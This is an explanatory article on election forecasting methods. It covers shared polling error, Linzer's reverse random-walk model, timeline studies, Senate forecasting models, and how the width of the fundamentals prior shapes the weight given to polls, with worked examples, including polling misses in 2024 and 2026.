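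The error that polls share probably has several causes. Polls miss the same hard-to-reach people, and pollsters use similar rules to guess who will vote, so a surprise in turnout affects them all. Errors in different races in the same state and year had correlations of 0.39 to 0.50, which fits that explanation, since the same unexpected electorate votes in all of them. Response rates fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012, yet the shared error didn't grow. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that weighting corrected most of the error from nonresponse but did little about the harder problem of predicting turnout.

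### Late swings that look like polling errors

A poll taken two weeks before an election can differ from the result because the poll was wrong or because voters changed their minds. The model of Shirani-Mehr and colleagues allows opinion to change only at a constant rate over the three weeks before the election, so any other movement counts as polling error.

Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, replaced the straight line with a random walk of small daily steps. Their model is a hidden Markov model, which treats polls as noisy readings of an underlying quantity that changes step by step. Forecasters had long used such models to predict results, but they ran theirs after the election and fixed its last step at the actual vote.

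For a large poll taken t days before the election, the gap between poll and result then has variance

tσ_w² + q²

around the shared error, where σ_w is the random-walk scale and q is the poll's own extra noise. Older polls have larger variances and count for less in the estimate of the shared error. With invented values of 0.3 points for σ_w and 2 points for q, a poll from the day before the election has a variance of 4.1 and one from 60 days out has 9.4, so the older poll gets less than half the weight. If opinion barely moves, σ_w is close to zero and old polls remain useful.

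Tierney and Volfovsky analyzed presidential polls from 2004 to 2020 and Senate polls from 1992 to 2020. They concluded that the straight-line method's estimates of shared polling errors were about 10% too extreme in presidential races and 25% too extreme in Senate races, and that it overstated the excess noise in presidential polls by a factor of two to three. Florida in 2016 shows why. Opinion moved towards Trump late and the last polls were fairly accurate, but as the researchers added older polls, the straight-line model became increasingly confident that polling had been biased towards Clinton.

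Their method is also less sensitive to the arbitrary choice of how many days of polling to include. Under the straight-line model, changing the cut-off date changed which party the polls seemed to favour in 67 of 221 presidential contests (30%), compared with 17% under the random walk. That is still a lot, which suggests that in many states the shared error was too close to zero to be sure of its direction.

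In the reanalysis, the shared error is smaller but not negligible. Reducing the Senate average of 2.1 points by the same proportion gives about 1.7, though the two studies cover different years. Both methods also show that polls overestimated the Democrats in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, by about 2 points in Tierney and Volfovsky's estimate.

### Polling errors in 2024 and 2026

Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* reports that its polls and those of other organizations underestimated support for Trump again in 2024, even though the pollsters had already adjusted for party affiliation. Pew added past presidential vote to its weights in June 2025.

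In the November 2026 midterms, the error went the other way. Pew's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) compared final averages from three polling aggregators with nearly complete counts in 27 Senate and governors' races and the national House vote. Polls had the direction right but generally understated the size of the Democratic win, most notably in Texas and Georgia. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) found that RealClearPolling's averages even had the wrong leader in the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race.

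Morris (2026) calculated that Democrats beat their polling averages from the last three weeks by 3.5 points, against a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. Only 2020, 1998 and 2016 were worse. In Senate races the average miss was 3.3 points, with misses of almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina. These are errors in the lead, so they must be halved to compare them with errors in two-party share. The Senate average becomes about 1.7 points of share. The Georgia miss becomes about 5 points, which is 1.9 times the shared polling error of 2.6 points derived above from earlier Senate races. Under a model with a shared error of 2.6 points, the Georgia miss would have been unusual but well within the range of possible outcomes.

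Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the polls in each race had been equally likely to miss in either direction, independently of the others, at least 18 misses in the same direction would happen about once in 230 elections. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, found that pollsters' average errors in the lead in six Senate races that had been toss-ups ranged from 2.1 points for The New York Times and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson. Emerson had final polls in only four of the six, so the comparison is a little uneven. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat.

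Morris blames the 2026 polling error on the models pollsters use to identify likely voters. In his own poll, respondents who said they would definitely vote had backed Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024. A survey of people who actually voted in 2026 found that they had backed her by about 5. The "definite" respondents favoured Democrats for the House by about 15 points, close to the 14-point result, while the average of public polls had Democrats ahead by about 9. This suggests that pollsters reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote. Morris concedes that his test would miss one kind of nonresponse, in which Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats avoided surveys. The test also relies mainly on one organization's polls.

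If he is right, the term for the population polled would not have fixed the error. That term can correct for differences between polls of likely voters and polls of all adults, but when most final polls use likely-voter models that err in the same direction, their shared error goes into ξ.

### Why the current polls cannot reveal the shared error

If twenty pollsters all find 48% for the Democrat in a state, true support could be 48%, or it could be 50% with every poll 2 points too low. The polls can't distinguish these cases because true support μ and the shared polling error ξ appear in the poll equation only as a sum. Adding any amount to μ and subtracting it from ξ leaves every θᵢ, and therefore the probability of every poll, unchanged. More polls give a more precise estimate of μ + ξ but no information about how to divide it. National polls don't help, because the same substitution in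 every state leaves their equation unchanged too.

Statisticians call such a quantity weakly identified. Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, defines this as a parameter whose posterior is hardly less uncertain than its prior. His simplest example is a regression with two predictors, in which the data constrain each coefficient less as the predictors become more alike. For polls from one state, μ and ξ are the extreme case because no poll can separate them, so the information to do so has to come from outside the polls. Part of it comes from the fundamentals forecast, and the rest comes from past elections, which inform the assumed size of ξ.

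The size of the shared polling error strongly affects the forecast. Suppose many polls of a Senate race average 52% for the Democrat on the eve of the election, and there is no other information. If the shared error is 2.6 points, the Democrat has a 78% chance of winning. If it is 2.1 points, in line with Tierney and Volfovsky's finding about Senate races, the chance rises to 83%. Leaving out the shared error makes the win look almost certain. Heidemanns and colleagues started with a polling error of 3% based on historical data, then checked whether the resulting forecasts looked reasonable.

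The same ambiguity affects house effects. The model can detect that one firm is more Democratic than another, but not which is closer to the truth. The textbook chapter *Hierarchical Models* describes the usual assumption, that for every pollster who leans one way another leans the opposite way, and notes that past elections contradict it. In 2026 AtlasIntel's final House poll had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, which was nearly exactly right, while the Silver Bulletin average was 8.9. A model with house effects centred on zero would have treated most of that gap as AtlasIntel's lean and pulled its number towards the average.

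The Economist's modellers also centred ξ on zero, assuming that polls are as likely to favour one party as the other. Polls underestimated Trump in 2016, 2020 and 2024, so a forecaster could shift the centre towards the Republicans. But if each error were equally likely to favour either party, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, and pollsters change their methods after every miss. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found errors centred roughly on zero from 1998 to 2014. A forecaster who had moved every Senate average 2 points of vote share towards the Republicans in 2026, to allow for errors like those of 2016 and 2020, would have more than doubled the average miss. Trump was not on the ballot that year, however, so we cannot tell from the midterms whether polls would underestimate him again.

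## Joining polls to the fundamentals forecast through a trend that ends on Election Day

In August, a forecaster has polls of current support and a fundamentals forecast for November. Averaging the two directly would treat the August answers as if voters had given them on Election Day. Linzer instead estimates support in every state on every day of the campaign, including the days still to come. The polls inform the estimates for the days when pollsters took them, and the fundamentals forecast informs the estimate for Election Day. A rule about how much support can change from one day to the next connects the two.

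### The state part and the national part

Linzer writes the Democrat's share in state s on day j as the sum of two parts on the logit scale:

logit(πₛⱼ) = βₛⱼ + δⱼ

The state part, βₛⱼ, is specific to each state and changes slowly. The national part, δⱼ, is the same in every state and covers short-term effects such as conventions. If a convention raises the Democrat's support everywhere for two weeks, δ rises and falls while the βs hardly change.

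Polls alone determine only the sum of β and δ, just as they determine only the sum of true support and the shared polling error. Linzer therefore fixes δ at zero on Election Day, so a state's predicted result depends only on its β. On any earlier day, δ measures how far the Democrat is running ahead of or behind the forecast nationally.

The fundamentals forecast enters as the prior for the state part on Election Day, which Linzer calls day J:

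βₛ,J ~ Normal(logit(mₛ), 1/τₛ)

Here mₛ is the state's fundamentals forecast and τₛ is the prior precision, which the forecaster chooses. For 2008, Linzer used a precision of 10 with his early forecast and 20 with his later one. For vote shares near 50%, these correspond to prior standard deviations of about 7.9 and 5.6 percentage points.

Both parts then follow a reverse random walk:

βₛ,ⱼ ~ Normal(βₛ,ⱼ₊₁, σ_β²)

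δⱼ ~ Normal(δⱼ₊₁, σ_δ²)

The model splits support in each state into a national trend and a state-specific trend. Each trend's value on a given day is its value the next day plus a small random change, and the model estimates the typical size of these changes from the polls. Splitting support helps most in states with few polls. Pollsters surveyed Indiana only six times between May and August 2008, so its estimated trend in those months came largely from movements in the other 49 states.

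No simple formula solves the model for 50 states and hundreds of days at once, so Linzer uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method that produces thousands of possible versions of the campaign. Versions that fit the polls and the prior better appear more often. In each version, he adds up the electors from the states the Democrat wins, and the fraction of versions with at least 270 is the Democrat's probability of winning the presidency.

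### Why the trend runs backwards in time

The random walk starts on Election Day because the fundamentals forecast is for that day. History gives a fair idea of how people will vote but not of how support will change before then. A model that started in May and ran forward would need a prior for May. Without information about November, its forecast of the result would be the latest estimate of support. Linzer notes that Aaron Strauss used a similar idea in 2007.

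Writing the walk backwards is a convenience and does not mean that November affects June. A random walk with no preferred starting level has the same probabilities in either direction, so a forward walk with the same prior on its last day would give identical estimates.

After the last poll, the expected path is a straight line from the current estimate of support to the Election Day forecast. The random walk alone would predict no movement, because its changes average zero, but the prior makes the line slope. If support is well above the fundamentals forecast today, some of the gap is probably a temporary swing. In Linzer's model, the national part returns all the way to zero by Election Day, while the state part moves only some of the way towards the fundamentals forecast, and moves further when the prior's precision is high. A candidate whose national polls are behind the forecast therefore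 gains ground in the projection. Two months before the 2008 election, polls in Florida had Obama below the fundamentals forecast, and the projection rose towards it.

*A forecast of the 2024 presidential election* (Rieke, 2024) describes an open-source model in which the trend likewise has less time to return to the prior as the election approaches. When Biden withdrew in July 2024, Rieke kept the Biden polls in the model. They no longer measured support for the nominee, but they still helped estimate pollsters' leans, the correlation between states and the speed at which opinion changes.

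### The forecast for a single state

With one state, and with vote shares in points instead of logits, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Let D be the Democrat's share on Election Day. Its prior is a normal distribution centred on m with variance σ_f². Suppose that every poll comes from the same day, h days before the election, and that the polls average y. Then

y = D + (h daily changes in support) + (shared polling error) + (sampling error)

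The errors are independent and average zero, so their variances add up. Each daily change has variance σ_w², so h of them have variance hσ_w². The shared polling error has variance σ_e², and the sampling error of the average has variance v. The poll average is therefore a noisy reading of D with variance hσ_w² + σ_e² + v. Weighting the prior and the polls by their precisions, as in the earlier example of a single poll, gives

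K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + hσ_w² + σ_e² + v)

forecast = m + K(y − m)

variance of the forecast = σ_f²(1 − K)

K is the weight on the polls. It grows with σ_f, since polls should count for more when the fundamentals forecast is less reliable. The other three terms lower it. The term hσ_w² allows for voters changing their minds before the election, and σ_e² allows for an error shared by all the polls. In his July 2024 critique *Why I don't buy 538's new election model*, Silver calls these "drift" and "error". The last term, v, is the only one that more interviews can reduce.

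Suppose that the fundamentals forecast is 49.5%, the polls average 52.5% with 60 days left, and the scales are σ_f = 3, σ_w = 0.2 and σ_e = 2 points, with v = 0.25. Then

K = 9 / (9 + 60 × 0.04 + 4 + 0.25) = 9 / 15.65 ≈ 0.58

The forecast is 49.5 + 0.58 × 3, or about 51.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The polls raise the Democrat's chance of carrying the state from 43% to 73%.

The model attributes about 0.8 points of the 3-point gap between polls and fundamentals to errors in the polls, so it estimates current support at 51.7%, not 52.5%. It predicts that another 0.5 points will disappear before the election, which leaves the forecast 1.7 points above the fundamentals.

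If the polls stay at 52.5% and only the date changes, K rises as the election approaches:

| Days left | Weight on the polls (K) | Forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.42 | 50.8% | 2.3 points |
| 120 | 0.50 | 51.0% | 2.1 points |
| 60 | 0.58 | 51.2% | 2.0 points |
| 30 | 0.62 | 51.4% | 1.8 points |
| 0 | 0.68 | 51.5% | 1.7 points |

Extra polling soon adds little to K. With 60 days left, a single 800-person poll would give a K of 0.49. About 12 such polls, or 10,000 respondents, would give a v of 0.25 and raise K to 0.58, and unlimited polling would add less than 0.01 more. Even on Election Day, unlimited polling would raise K only to 9 / (9 + 4), about 0.69, because the shared polling error remains. K reaches 1 only if the forecaster assumes that the polls have no shared error or puts no trust in the fundamentals.

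Many states never get as many polls as the example assumes. Linzer (2014), in *The Future of Election Forecasting*, estimates that consistently accurate forecasts need at least 20 polls per state in the last three months. Most states had far fewer in 2012. He also mentions pulling forecasts towards a tie, instead of towards a fundamentals forecast, to prevent overconfidence. This means setting m to 50 in the formula, which would change the example's forecast to 51.4%.

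The value of σ_w is harder to settle. In 2008, 98% of the daily changes that Linzer's model estimated in the states were smaller than half a point. If the changes were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 0.2 points, the value used in the example. The true figure could be higher, because a trend estimated from noisy polls is smoother than real opinion. Older campaigns also point to a higher value. In Lock and Gelman's analysis of Gallup polls, the variance of the gap between opinion and the final result grew roughly linearly, as a random walk implies, by about 8 squared points for each month before the election. That works out to a σ_w of about 0.5 points a day, which would lower K in the example from 0.58 to 0.32. A forecaster who expects campaigns to swing as they did in the twentieth century would therefore give September polls about half as much weight.

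### How the model did on the 2008 election

Linzer tested the model by replaying the 2008 campaign with 1,731 state polls from more than 150 organisations. He fitted the model every two weeks from 16 weeks before the election through Election Day, nine times in all, using only the polls available at each point.

Four months before the election, polls reduced the average state error of the early Time for Change forecast by only 0.3 points. Most of the improvement came in the last six weeks, and by Election Day the average error was 1.4 points. The final forecast was within one point of the result in 27 states and picked the wrong winner only in Indiana. The fundamentals forecast alone had picked the wrong winner in four states. The largest errors were in safe states with few polls.

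Linzer also ran the model with the less accurate prior, based on each state's average over the previous four elections. By Election Day that version also had an average error of 1.4 points, so with this many polls the choice of prior hardly affected the final forecast. The choice mattered more two months before the election, when the model gave Obama a nearly 100% chance of winning with the Time for Change prior and 87% with the four-election prior.

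This is a favourable test for the model. Linzer designed it after the election and judged which precisions were reasonable partly by how well they worked in that election. Obama won by about 7 points, so a model could be too confident and still predict the right winner. The average final error was 1.4 points, so the polls' shared error must have been small that year.

A large shared error would have caused more trouble, because Linzer's model has no term for it. The model also doesn't estimate house effects, since the typical pollster released only two state polls. In the one-state formula, removing σ_e raises K on Election Day from 0.68 to 0.97 and cuts the standard deviation from 1.7 points to 0.5. There were already signs of the problem in 2008, when the model's 90% intervals contained the result in 80% to 90% of states until the last two weeks, but in fewer than 80% after that. Linzer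 attributes the shortfall mainly to states with few polls. The later models at The Economist kept the reverse random walk and added the missing error terms.

### When polls become informative

Political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien have studied how early polls predict results without assuming a random walk. Their book, *The Timeline of Presidential Elections*, draws on nearly 2,000 national polls from every presidential election between 1952 and 2008. According to Political Wire (2012), it finds that polls from the start of the election year have virtually no predictive power.

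Wlezien, Jennings and Erikson, in *The “Timeline” Method of Studying Electoral Dynamics*, explain the approach. Polls within one campaign are too patchy and noisy to analyse as a continuous series, so the researchers compare elections with each other. They take the polls from, say, 200 days before every election and fit a straight line that predicts the final vote from the poll share:

vote = a + b × poll

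They then do the same for 199 days, 198 days and so on. The slope b is the fraction of a poll lead that typically lasts until Election Day. With a slope of 0.8, a 10-point lead should shrink to 8 points. The slope is similar to K, but the line pulls the polls towards the average of past results instead of the fundamentals forecast for this election.

A second statistic, R-squared, is the fraction of the variation in results that the polls account for. John Sides, a political scientist who published an early version of Erikson and Wlezien's graph, reports that R-squared is close to zero 300 days before the election. It rises sharply over the next three months, while the primaries make the likely nominees better known, and again in the final three months. The one-state formula does not produce the sharp early rise because it uses the same σ_w every day. A forecaster who starts in January should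 probably allow for larger changes during the primaries than in the summer.

The pattern also holds outside the United States. *The Timeline of Elections* (2015) compares countries and finds that polls taken 200 days before the vote miss by about 6 points in presidential elections and 4 points in parliamentary ones.

Early polls may look unreliable partly because their samples are small, rather than because voters change their minds. Wlezien and colleagues conclude that sampling error has only a minor effect on their method, because support differs so much between elections. The objection is stronger for state polls. FiveThirtyEight (538 by 2024) based its expectations on a chart in which polls did little to predict the result until about 75 days before the election. Silver objects that the chart used state polling averages, many based on only a few surveys, and included older campaigns,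 going back to 1948, in which polls moved more. Both choices make σ_w look larger than it probably is now. His criticism concerns how much polls move more than when they move.

Some evidence also supports attaching the fundamentals to the end of the campaign. A London School of Economics analysis (LSE, 2014) divides the variation in daily polls into a part that voters' views of the economy explain and a part that they don't. The economic part is small early in the election year but grows until it is only slightly smaller than the other. That growth fits a model in which fundamentals describe November better than they describe March, while the size of the unexplained part suggests keeping the prior fairly wide.

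### Separate forecasts for the nation and the states

Lock and Gelman had combined polls with fundamentals without a daily trend. They forecast the national vote and the states' relative positions separately, and the polls got very different weights in the two forecasts. For the national vote, their prior was Douglas Hibbs's forecast based on income growth and military deaths, which gave Obama 53.75% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The February 2008 polls, with a combined sample of about 27,000 people, gave him 51.4%. Despite the large sample, the polls had a weight of only 0.06 because of the 8.6-point uncertainty about how opinion would move by November, so the forecast moved to 53.6%. This was within 0.1 points of the result, an accuracy that Lock and Gelman attributed to luck.

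The February polls had a much larger weight for the states' relative positions, about 0.4, than for the national vote, because the gap between a state such as Ohio and the nation changes much less during a campaign than the national vote does. The variance of that gap grew by about 2 squared points a month, a quarter of the national rate. The same polls taken in October would have had weights of 0.35 for the national vote and about 0.9 for the states' relative positions. An early state poll is therefore useful mainly for ranking the states.

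Lock and Gelman then simulated 100,000 elections by adding a random national vote to a random position for each state. Without polls taken after February, their state forecasts had a root mean square error of 3.1 points, compared with 2.5 for FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, which used polls up to the election. Linzer's model similarly separates state and national parts, but it can use every new poll and estimate from the polls how fast each part is changing. Lock and Gelman estimated those rates from past campaigns, which is safer when a year has few polls and worse when a campaign is unusually calm or volatile.

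### A Senate model that learns the weights from past results

Both methods assume that a perfect measurement of opinion on Election Day would equal the result. Chen, Garnett and Montgomery, in *Polls, Context, and Time*, drop that assumption for Senate races, where there are fewer polls but many more past results. Their data cover 501 results and more than 7,900 polls since 1992.

Their model has two stages. The first estimates a candidate's support t days from the election, with t negative before it, as

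f(t) = a + bt + η(t)

Here a is support on Election Day, b is the slope of a straight-line trend, and η(t) is a smooth curve that lets support depart from the line. The curve has a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over functions whose values on nearby days are similar. The prior for a is based on the candidate's party, the state's partisan lean and whether the candidate has held office before. It has a standard deviation of 10 points, so a few polls outweigh it.

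If a challenger has been gaining for two months, this straight-line trend carries the gain forward to Election Day, whereas Linzer's random walk, which is tied to a prior, predicts that part of it will fade. Chen and colleagues argue that Senate challengers are often unknown until late in the race, so a steady rise can reflect voters learning who they are.

In the second stage, a regression predicts the vote from the projected support, the state's lean, the candidate's experience and an effect for each election year. Chen and colleagues train it on past results separately for each day from 56 days before the election to Election Day, using only the polls available by that day. The weight on the polls therefore depends on how well polls that far from the election have predicted the vote.

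They compared this model with a random walk adapted from Linzer's and with their own first stage alone, leaving out each election year from 1992 to 2016 in turn:

| Model | Typical error, 56 days out | Typical error, Election Day | Results inside 95% intervals, Election Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 8.2 points | 5.3 points | 95% |
| Random walk | 8.5 points | 6.0 points | 53% |
| First stage only | 10.2 points | 7.5 points | 75% |

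Chen and colleagues present the Gaussian process as an improvement on the random walk, but on its own it had larger errors than the random walk, although it picked more winners. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the second stage. The random walk's main failing was that its intervals were far too narrow at every distance from the election. The one-state formula predicts this for a model with no shared polling error, especially in Senate races, where the shared error is large. The adapted random walk also had no national component and used settings that Linzer had chosen for presidential elections, so the comparison is not evidence against reverse random walks in general.

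Chen and colleagues then forecast the 2020 Senate races before the vote. They picked the winner in 30 of 32, missing only Maine and North Carolina. Only Maine's result fell outside its 95% interval. Presidential forecasters cannot easily copy the second stage because they have few independent national results to train it on.

### Weighted averages

Some forecasters average separate forecasts from polls and fundamentals instead of fitting a joint model. In July 2024, Silver's polling estimate had Biden 2 points behind nationally, and his fundamentals forecast had Biden winning by 2.5. Weighting the polls 70% and the fundamentals 30% gave a projected loss of about 0.6 points. With the other values in the running example, a K of 0.7 that far from the election would require a prior scale of about 4.5 points. Silver describes his fundamentals forecast as a weak prior that forecasters should readily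 discard once there are enough polls.

Silver's model subtracts some temporary swings directly, whereas Linzer's absorbs them in its national component. Silver (2024), in *2024 presidential election model methodology update*, assumes that a party's convention temporarily improves its candidate's margin by at most about 2.5 points, and adjusts the polls to remove this effect.

538 moved from a joint model to a weighted average in August 2024, after its forecasts had stayed much closer to the fundamentals than its developers intended. The new method, Bayesian stacking, sets the weights from each forecast's uncertainty. 538 (2024) reports a weight on polls of 65% at 200 days before the election, 81% at 69 days and 98.5% on Election Day. The one-state formula would give the polls much less weight on Election Day. 538's fundamentals forecast had a standard deviation of 9 points on the margin,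 or 4.5 points of vote share, so with a shared polling error of 2 points the polls would get about 84%, however many there were. 538 includes polling error in its final uncertainty but not in the weights. The fundamentals therefore can't hedge against polls that are all wrong in the same direction, which is when a second source of evidence would be most useful.

Averaging also changes the uncertainty. 538 draws some of its simulated elections from the polls forecast and the rest from the fundamentals forecast. In the running example, with a weight of 0.58, this method gives the same central forecast of 51.2%, but it raises the standard deviation from 2.0 to 3.1 points and lowers the Democrat's chance of winning from 73% to 66%. Disagreement between the two forecasts makes the mixture less certain, whereas a joint model produces a forecast more certain than either source alone. 538 acknowledges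 that its intervals shrink less than they would in an ordinary Bayesian update, and accepts this in return for weights that it can explain to readers. The wider interval also gives some protection if one of the two forecasts is wrong.

For the 2026 midterms, FiftyPlusOne, the polling site for which Morris built a new model, stacked separate forecasts from polls, fundamentals and expert ratings. Its polls forecast includes an expected loss for the president's party, which has usually lost ground between the summer and a midterm election. As of July 30, this moved every race towards the Democrats by 1.7 points of margin. Silver's model, described in *flipr midterms model methodology*, blends polls and fundamentals more evenly for midterm races than for presidential ones, where it relies mostly on polls by Election Day. K, the weight on the polls, is lower for congressional races because they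 have fewer polls and because about 500 contests in each midterm provide many more past results for estimating the fundamentals.

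## How the width of the prior sets trust in fundamentals and confidence in a winner

The prior scale (σ_f) is the typical distance the forecaster expects between the Election Day vote and the fundamentals forecast. It helps determine how far the polls can move the centre of a blended forecast, and it limits how wide that forecast can be. A candidate's chance of winning depends on both the centre and the width, so the same small scale can make a forecast look cautious in one race and overconfident in another.

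A prior with a scale of 3 points is as informative as an Election Day poll of about 280 respondents with no error except sampling. A scale of 1 point is equivalent to 2,500 respondents, and a scale of 6 points to only about 70.

### Moving the centre and changing the spread

In the running example, polls taken 60 days before the election average 52.5% for the Democrat. The error in that average as a prediction of the result has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, which combines drift in opinion, shared polling error and sampling error. The table keeps the polls fixed and varies the prior scale for two fundamentals forecasts (m), one of 49.5%, which has the Democrat narrowly losing, and one of 52%, which agrees with the polls.

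| Prior scale | Weight on the polls (K) | Standard deviation of the forecast | Forecast if m = 49.5% | Chance of winning | Forecast if m = 52% | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.13 | 0.9 points | 49.9% | 45% | 52.1% | 99% |
| 2 points | 0.38 | 1.6 | 50.6% | 65% | 52.2% | 92% |
| 3 points | 0.58 | 2.0 | 51.2% | 73% | 52.3% | 88% |
| 6 points | 0.84 | 2.4 | 52.0% | 80% | 52.4% | 85% |
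| Unlimited | 1 | 2.6 | 52.5% | 83% | 52.5% | 83% |

With an unlimited prior scale, the forecaster ignores the fundamentals, so the Democrat's chance of winning is 83% whether or not they agree with the polls. As the scale shrinks, that chance rises if the fundamentals agree with the polls and falls if they disagree.

Changing the centre and the spread separately shows why. When the sources disagree, a scale of 3 points gives the Democrat a 73% chance. Cutting the scale to 1 point moves the centre from 51.2% to 49.9%, which alone would lower the chance to 48%. It also cuts the standard deviation from 2.0 to 0.9 points, which alone would raise the chance to 91%. When both happen together, the change in the centre has the larger effect because it removes the lead that a narrower spread would have made safer. When the sources agree, the centre hardly moves and almost all of the change comes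 from the spread.

The standard deviation is the same in both cases because the variance, σ_f²(1 − K), depends on neither the poll result nor the fundamentals forecast. A joint model of this kind therefore has the same uncertainty when its two sources are 10 points apart as when they match.

Setting the prior's scale too small does the most harm when polls and fundamentals agree, because nothing in the result looks odd. Suppose fundamentals forecasts actually miss by about 3 points, but the forecaster uses a scale of 1. The published chance of an upset is then about 1 in 75, when it should be about 1 in 8. When polls and fundamentals disagree, the same mistake produces a forecast near 50%, which readers may mistake for caution even though its range of vote shares is far too narrow.

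When the fundamentals forecast only slightly favours the poll leader, the prior's scale barely affects the leader's chance of winning. With m at 50.5%, the Democrat's chance stays between 78% and 83% at every scale of 1 point or more, because its effects on the centre and the spread nearly cancel.

The problem remains even with more polls, because the polls may share an error on Election Day, when no drift remains. With m at 49.5%, the Democrat's chance of winning that day is 53% with a scale of 1 point, 82% with a scale of 3 and 87% with a scale of 6.

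### Linzer's test on the 2008 election

Linzer sets the prior's precision (τ) on the logit scale. Near an even race, the prior's standard deviation is about 25/√τ percentage points, which is 7.9 points for his value of 10 and 5.6 for his value of 20. A precision of 100 would give 2.5 points.

To test these choices, he refitted his model of the 2008 campaign with several values of τ and counted how many states' results fell inside the model's 90% intervals. His chosen values kept coverage between 80% and 90% until the last two weeks. Values above 20 made the intervals misleadingly narrow, so he advises against them. He also warns that a very high τ would keep the forecasts from responding to polls until just before the election. It would also lead the forecaster to misjudge which states are competitive.

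In Indiana, the fundamentals forecast was about 5.5 points too low for Obama. At τ = 20, that miss is about one standard deviation of the prior, which is ordinary. With a tighter prior of τ = 100, it would have been 2.2 standard deviations, and the polls would have had to overcome a prior under which the actual result was very unlikely.

A scale of 5.6 points is wide, though. The later fundamentals forecast missed by 2.6 points in the average state, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.3 points if the misses were normally distributed. A scale of that size should have produced good coverage if the rest of the model had been right. But Linzer's model has no term for house effects or shared polling error, and he expected this to make it overconfident. The wide prior probably offset some of that overconfidence.

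The width of the prior could compensate only while the prior still affected the forecast. Two months before the election, the 90% interval for Florida was 3.5 points either side of the forecast, compared with about 9 points for the prior alone. By then the polls had removed about 85% of the prior's variance. Linzer therefore did not attribute the drop in coverage in the final two weeks to his choice of τ.

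The test covers a single election, in which the national forecast was only 0.6 points too high. If it had been 4 points too high, nearly every state's forecast would have been off in the same direction, and the same values of τ would have looked worse. Lauderdale and Linzer's later study of the 1952 to 2012 elections gives some independent support for a wide state prior, since it implied a standard deviation of about 5 points for a state forecast.

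### Changing the scale in a replay of 2016

Linzer's test checks whether a model's intervals are wide enough. Another is to change the scale in a model with all its error terms and measure how much the forecasts move. Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2025) did this with The Economist's model in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*. In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, they replay the 2016 campaign as it stood 90 days before the election.

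The model has nearly 14,000 parameters, so refitting it after every small change takes a long time. Han and colleagues instead start from 1,000 simulated versions of the campaign produced under the original settings. When a setting changes slightly, their method reweights each version according to how much more or less probable the new setting makes it. If a few versions end up with most of the weight after several changes, the method runs a short new simulation to restore variety. Han and colleagues moved through each experiment in 30 small steps. The final averages were nearly identical to those from full refits and took less time to compute.

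They ran four kinds of experiment:

- They multiplied the variances and covariances of the Election Day prior by a factor that ranged from 0.8 to 1.25. The standard deviation changes with the square root of the variance, so the prior scale shrank by up to 11% or grew by up to 12%.
- They rescaled the variance of the daily random walk in a similar way.
- They raised and lowered the fundamentals forecast for California alone.
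- They added an imaginary, evenly split NBC poll of Pennsylvania, taken 80 days before the election, and increased its size from 20 to 600 respondents.

In most states the model's forecast was more favourable to Hillary Clinton than the fundamentals forecast. Tightening the prior pulled the forecasts back towards the fundamentals, most clearly in Utah. The effect appeared across the states but was smaller in California and Ohio, which had many polls. In Arkansas, which had only one state poll by that date, loosening the prior raised Clinton's forecast. Han and colleagues report "more mixed results" from changing the random-walk scale. They conclude in their abstract that forecasts respond to the forecaster's confidence in the fundamentals and less to the random-walk scale. When a forecaster wants to rely more on fundamentals because the polls may be biased, they recommend adjusting the prior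 scale instead of restricting how much the trend can vary.

The one-state formula explains much of this. The random walk contributes only one part of the polls' variance, hσ_w², alongside the shared polling error and the sampling error. For a small percentage change in variance, the random walk's effect on K therefore equals the prior's effect multiplied by

hσ_w² / (hσ_w² + σ_e² + v),

and it goes in the opposite direction. This fraction is the share of the polls' variance that comes from drift. With the running example's values, it is 12% at 14 days before the election and 46% at 90 days.

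Larger changes show the difference more clearly:

| Change to the model | K, 14 days out | K, 90 days out |
|---|---|---|
| Raise prior scale from 2 to 4 points | 0.45 → 0.77 | 0.34 → 0.67 |
| Raise random-walk scale from 0.1 to 0.3 points | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.64 → 0.42 |

Two weeks before an election, opinion has little time to move, so even tripling the random-walk scale barely changes the weight on the polls. At 90 days, tripling it changes the weight a great deal. The scale had a weak effect in the 2016 replay partly because the changes were small. In the running example at 90 days, multiplying the prior variance by 0.8 and by 1.25 gives poll weights of 0.48 and 0.59, while doing the same to the random-walk variance gives 0.56 and 0.51. With a 3-point gap between polls and fundamentals, the forecast would differ by about a third of a point between the two prior variances, and by half as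 much between the two random-walk variances. The difference between a σ_w suited to the calm campaigns of recent years and one suited to the swings of 1988 is much larger than the changes in this example.

The random-walk scale also affects how quickly older polls lose relevance to current support, which may explain the mixed results. With a larger scale, the estimated trend follows recent polls more closely. That can raise a candidate's forecast in a state where the latest polls are good and lower it where they are bad, whatever the fundamentals forecast is.

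The California experiment changed the centre of the prior instead of its width. In the formula, moving m by 1 point moves the forecast by 1 − K points, or about 0.4 points in the running example at 60 days. California's forecast responded visibly, even though the state had many polls. The Pennsylvania experiment added an imaginary poll instead of changing the prior. The poll had a noticeable effect even at 200 respondents, a modest size for a poll in that state. Its date probably helped, because it was ten days after the cut-off for the real polls.

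These experiments measure how much the forecast changes with the scale of the prior, but they don't show which scale predicts best. The 2016 polls overestimated Clinton in several Midwestern states, so a tighter prior would have helped wherever the fundamentals forecast was lower than the polls. This is little evidence about whether a tighter prior would help in an election where the polls miss in the other direction.

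### The dispute over 538's forecast in July 2024

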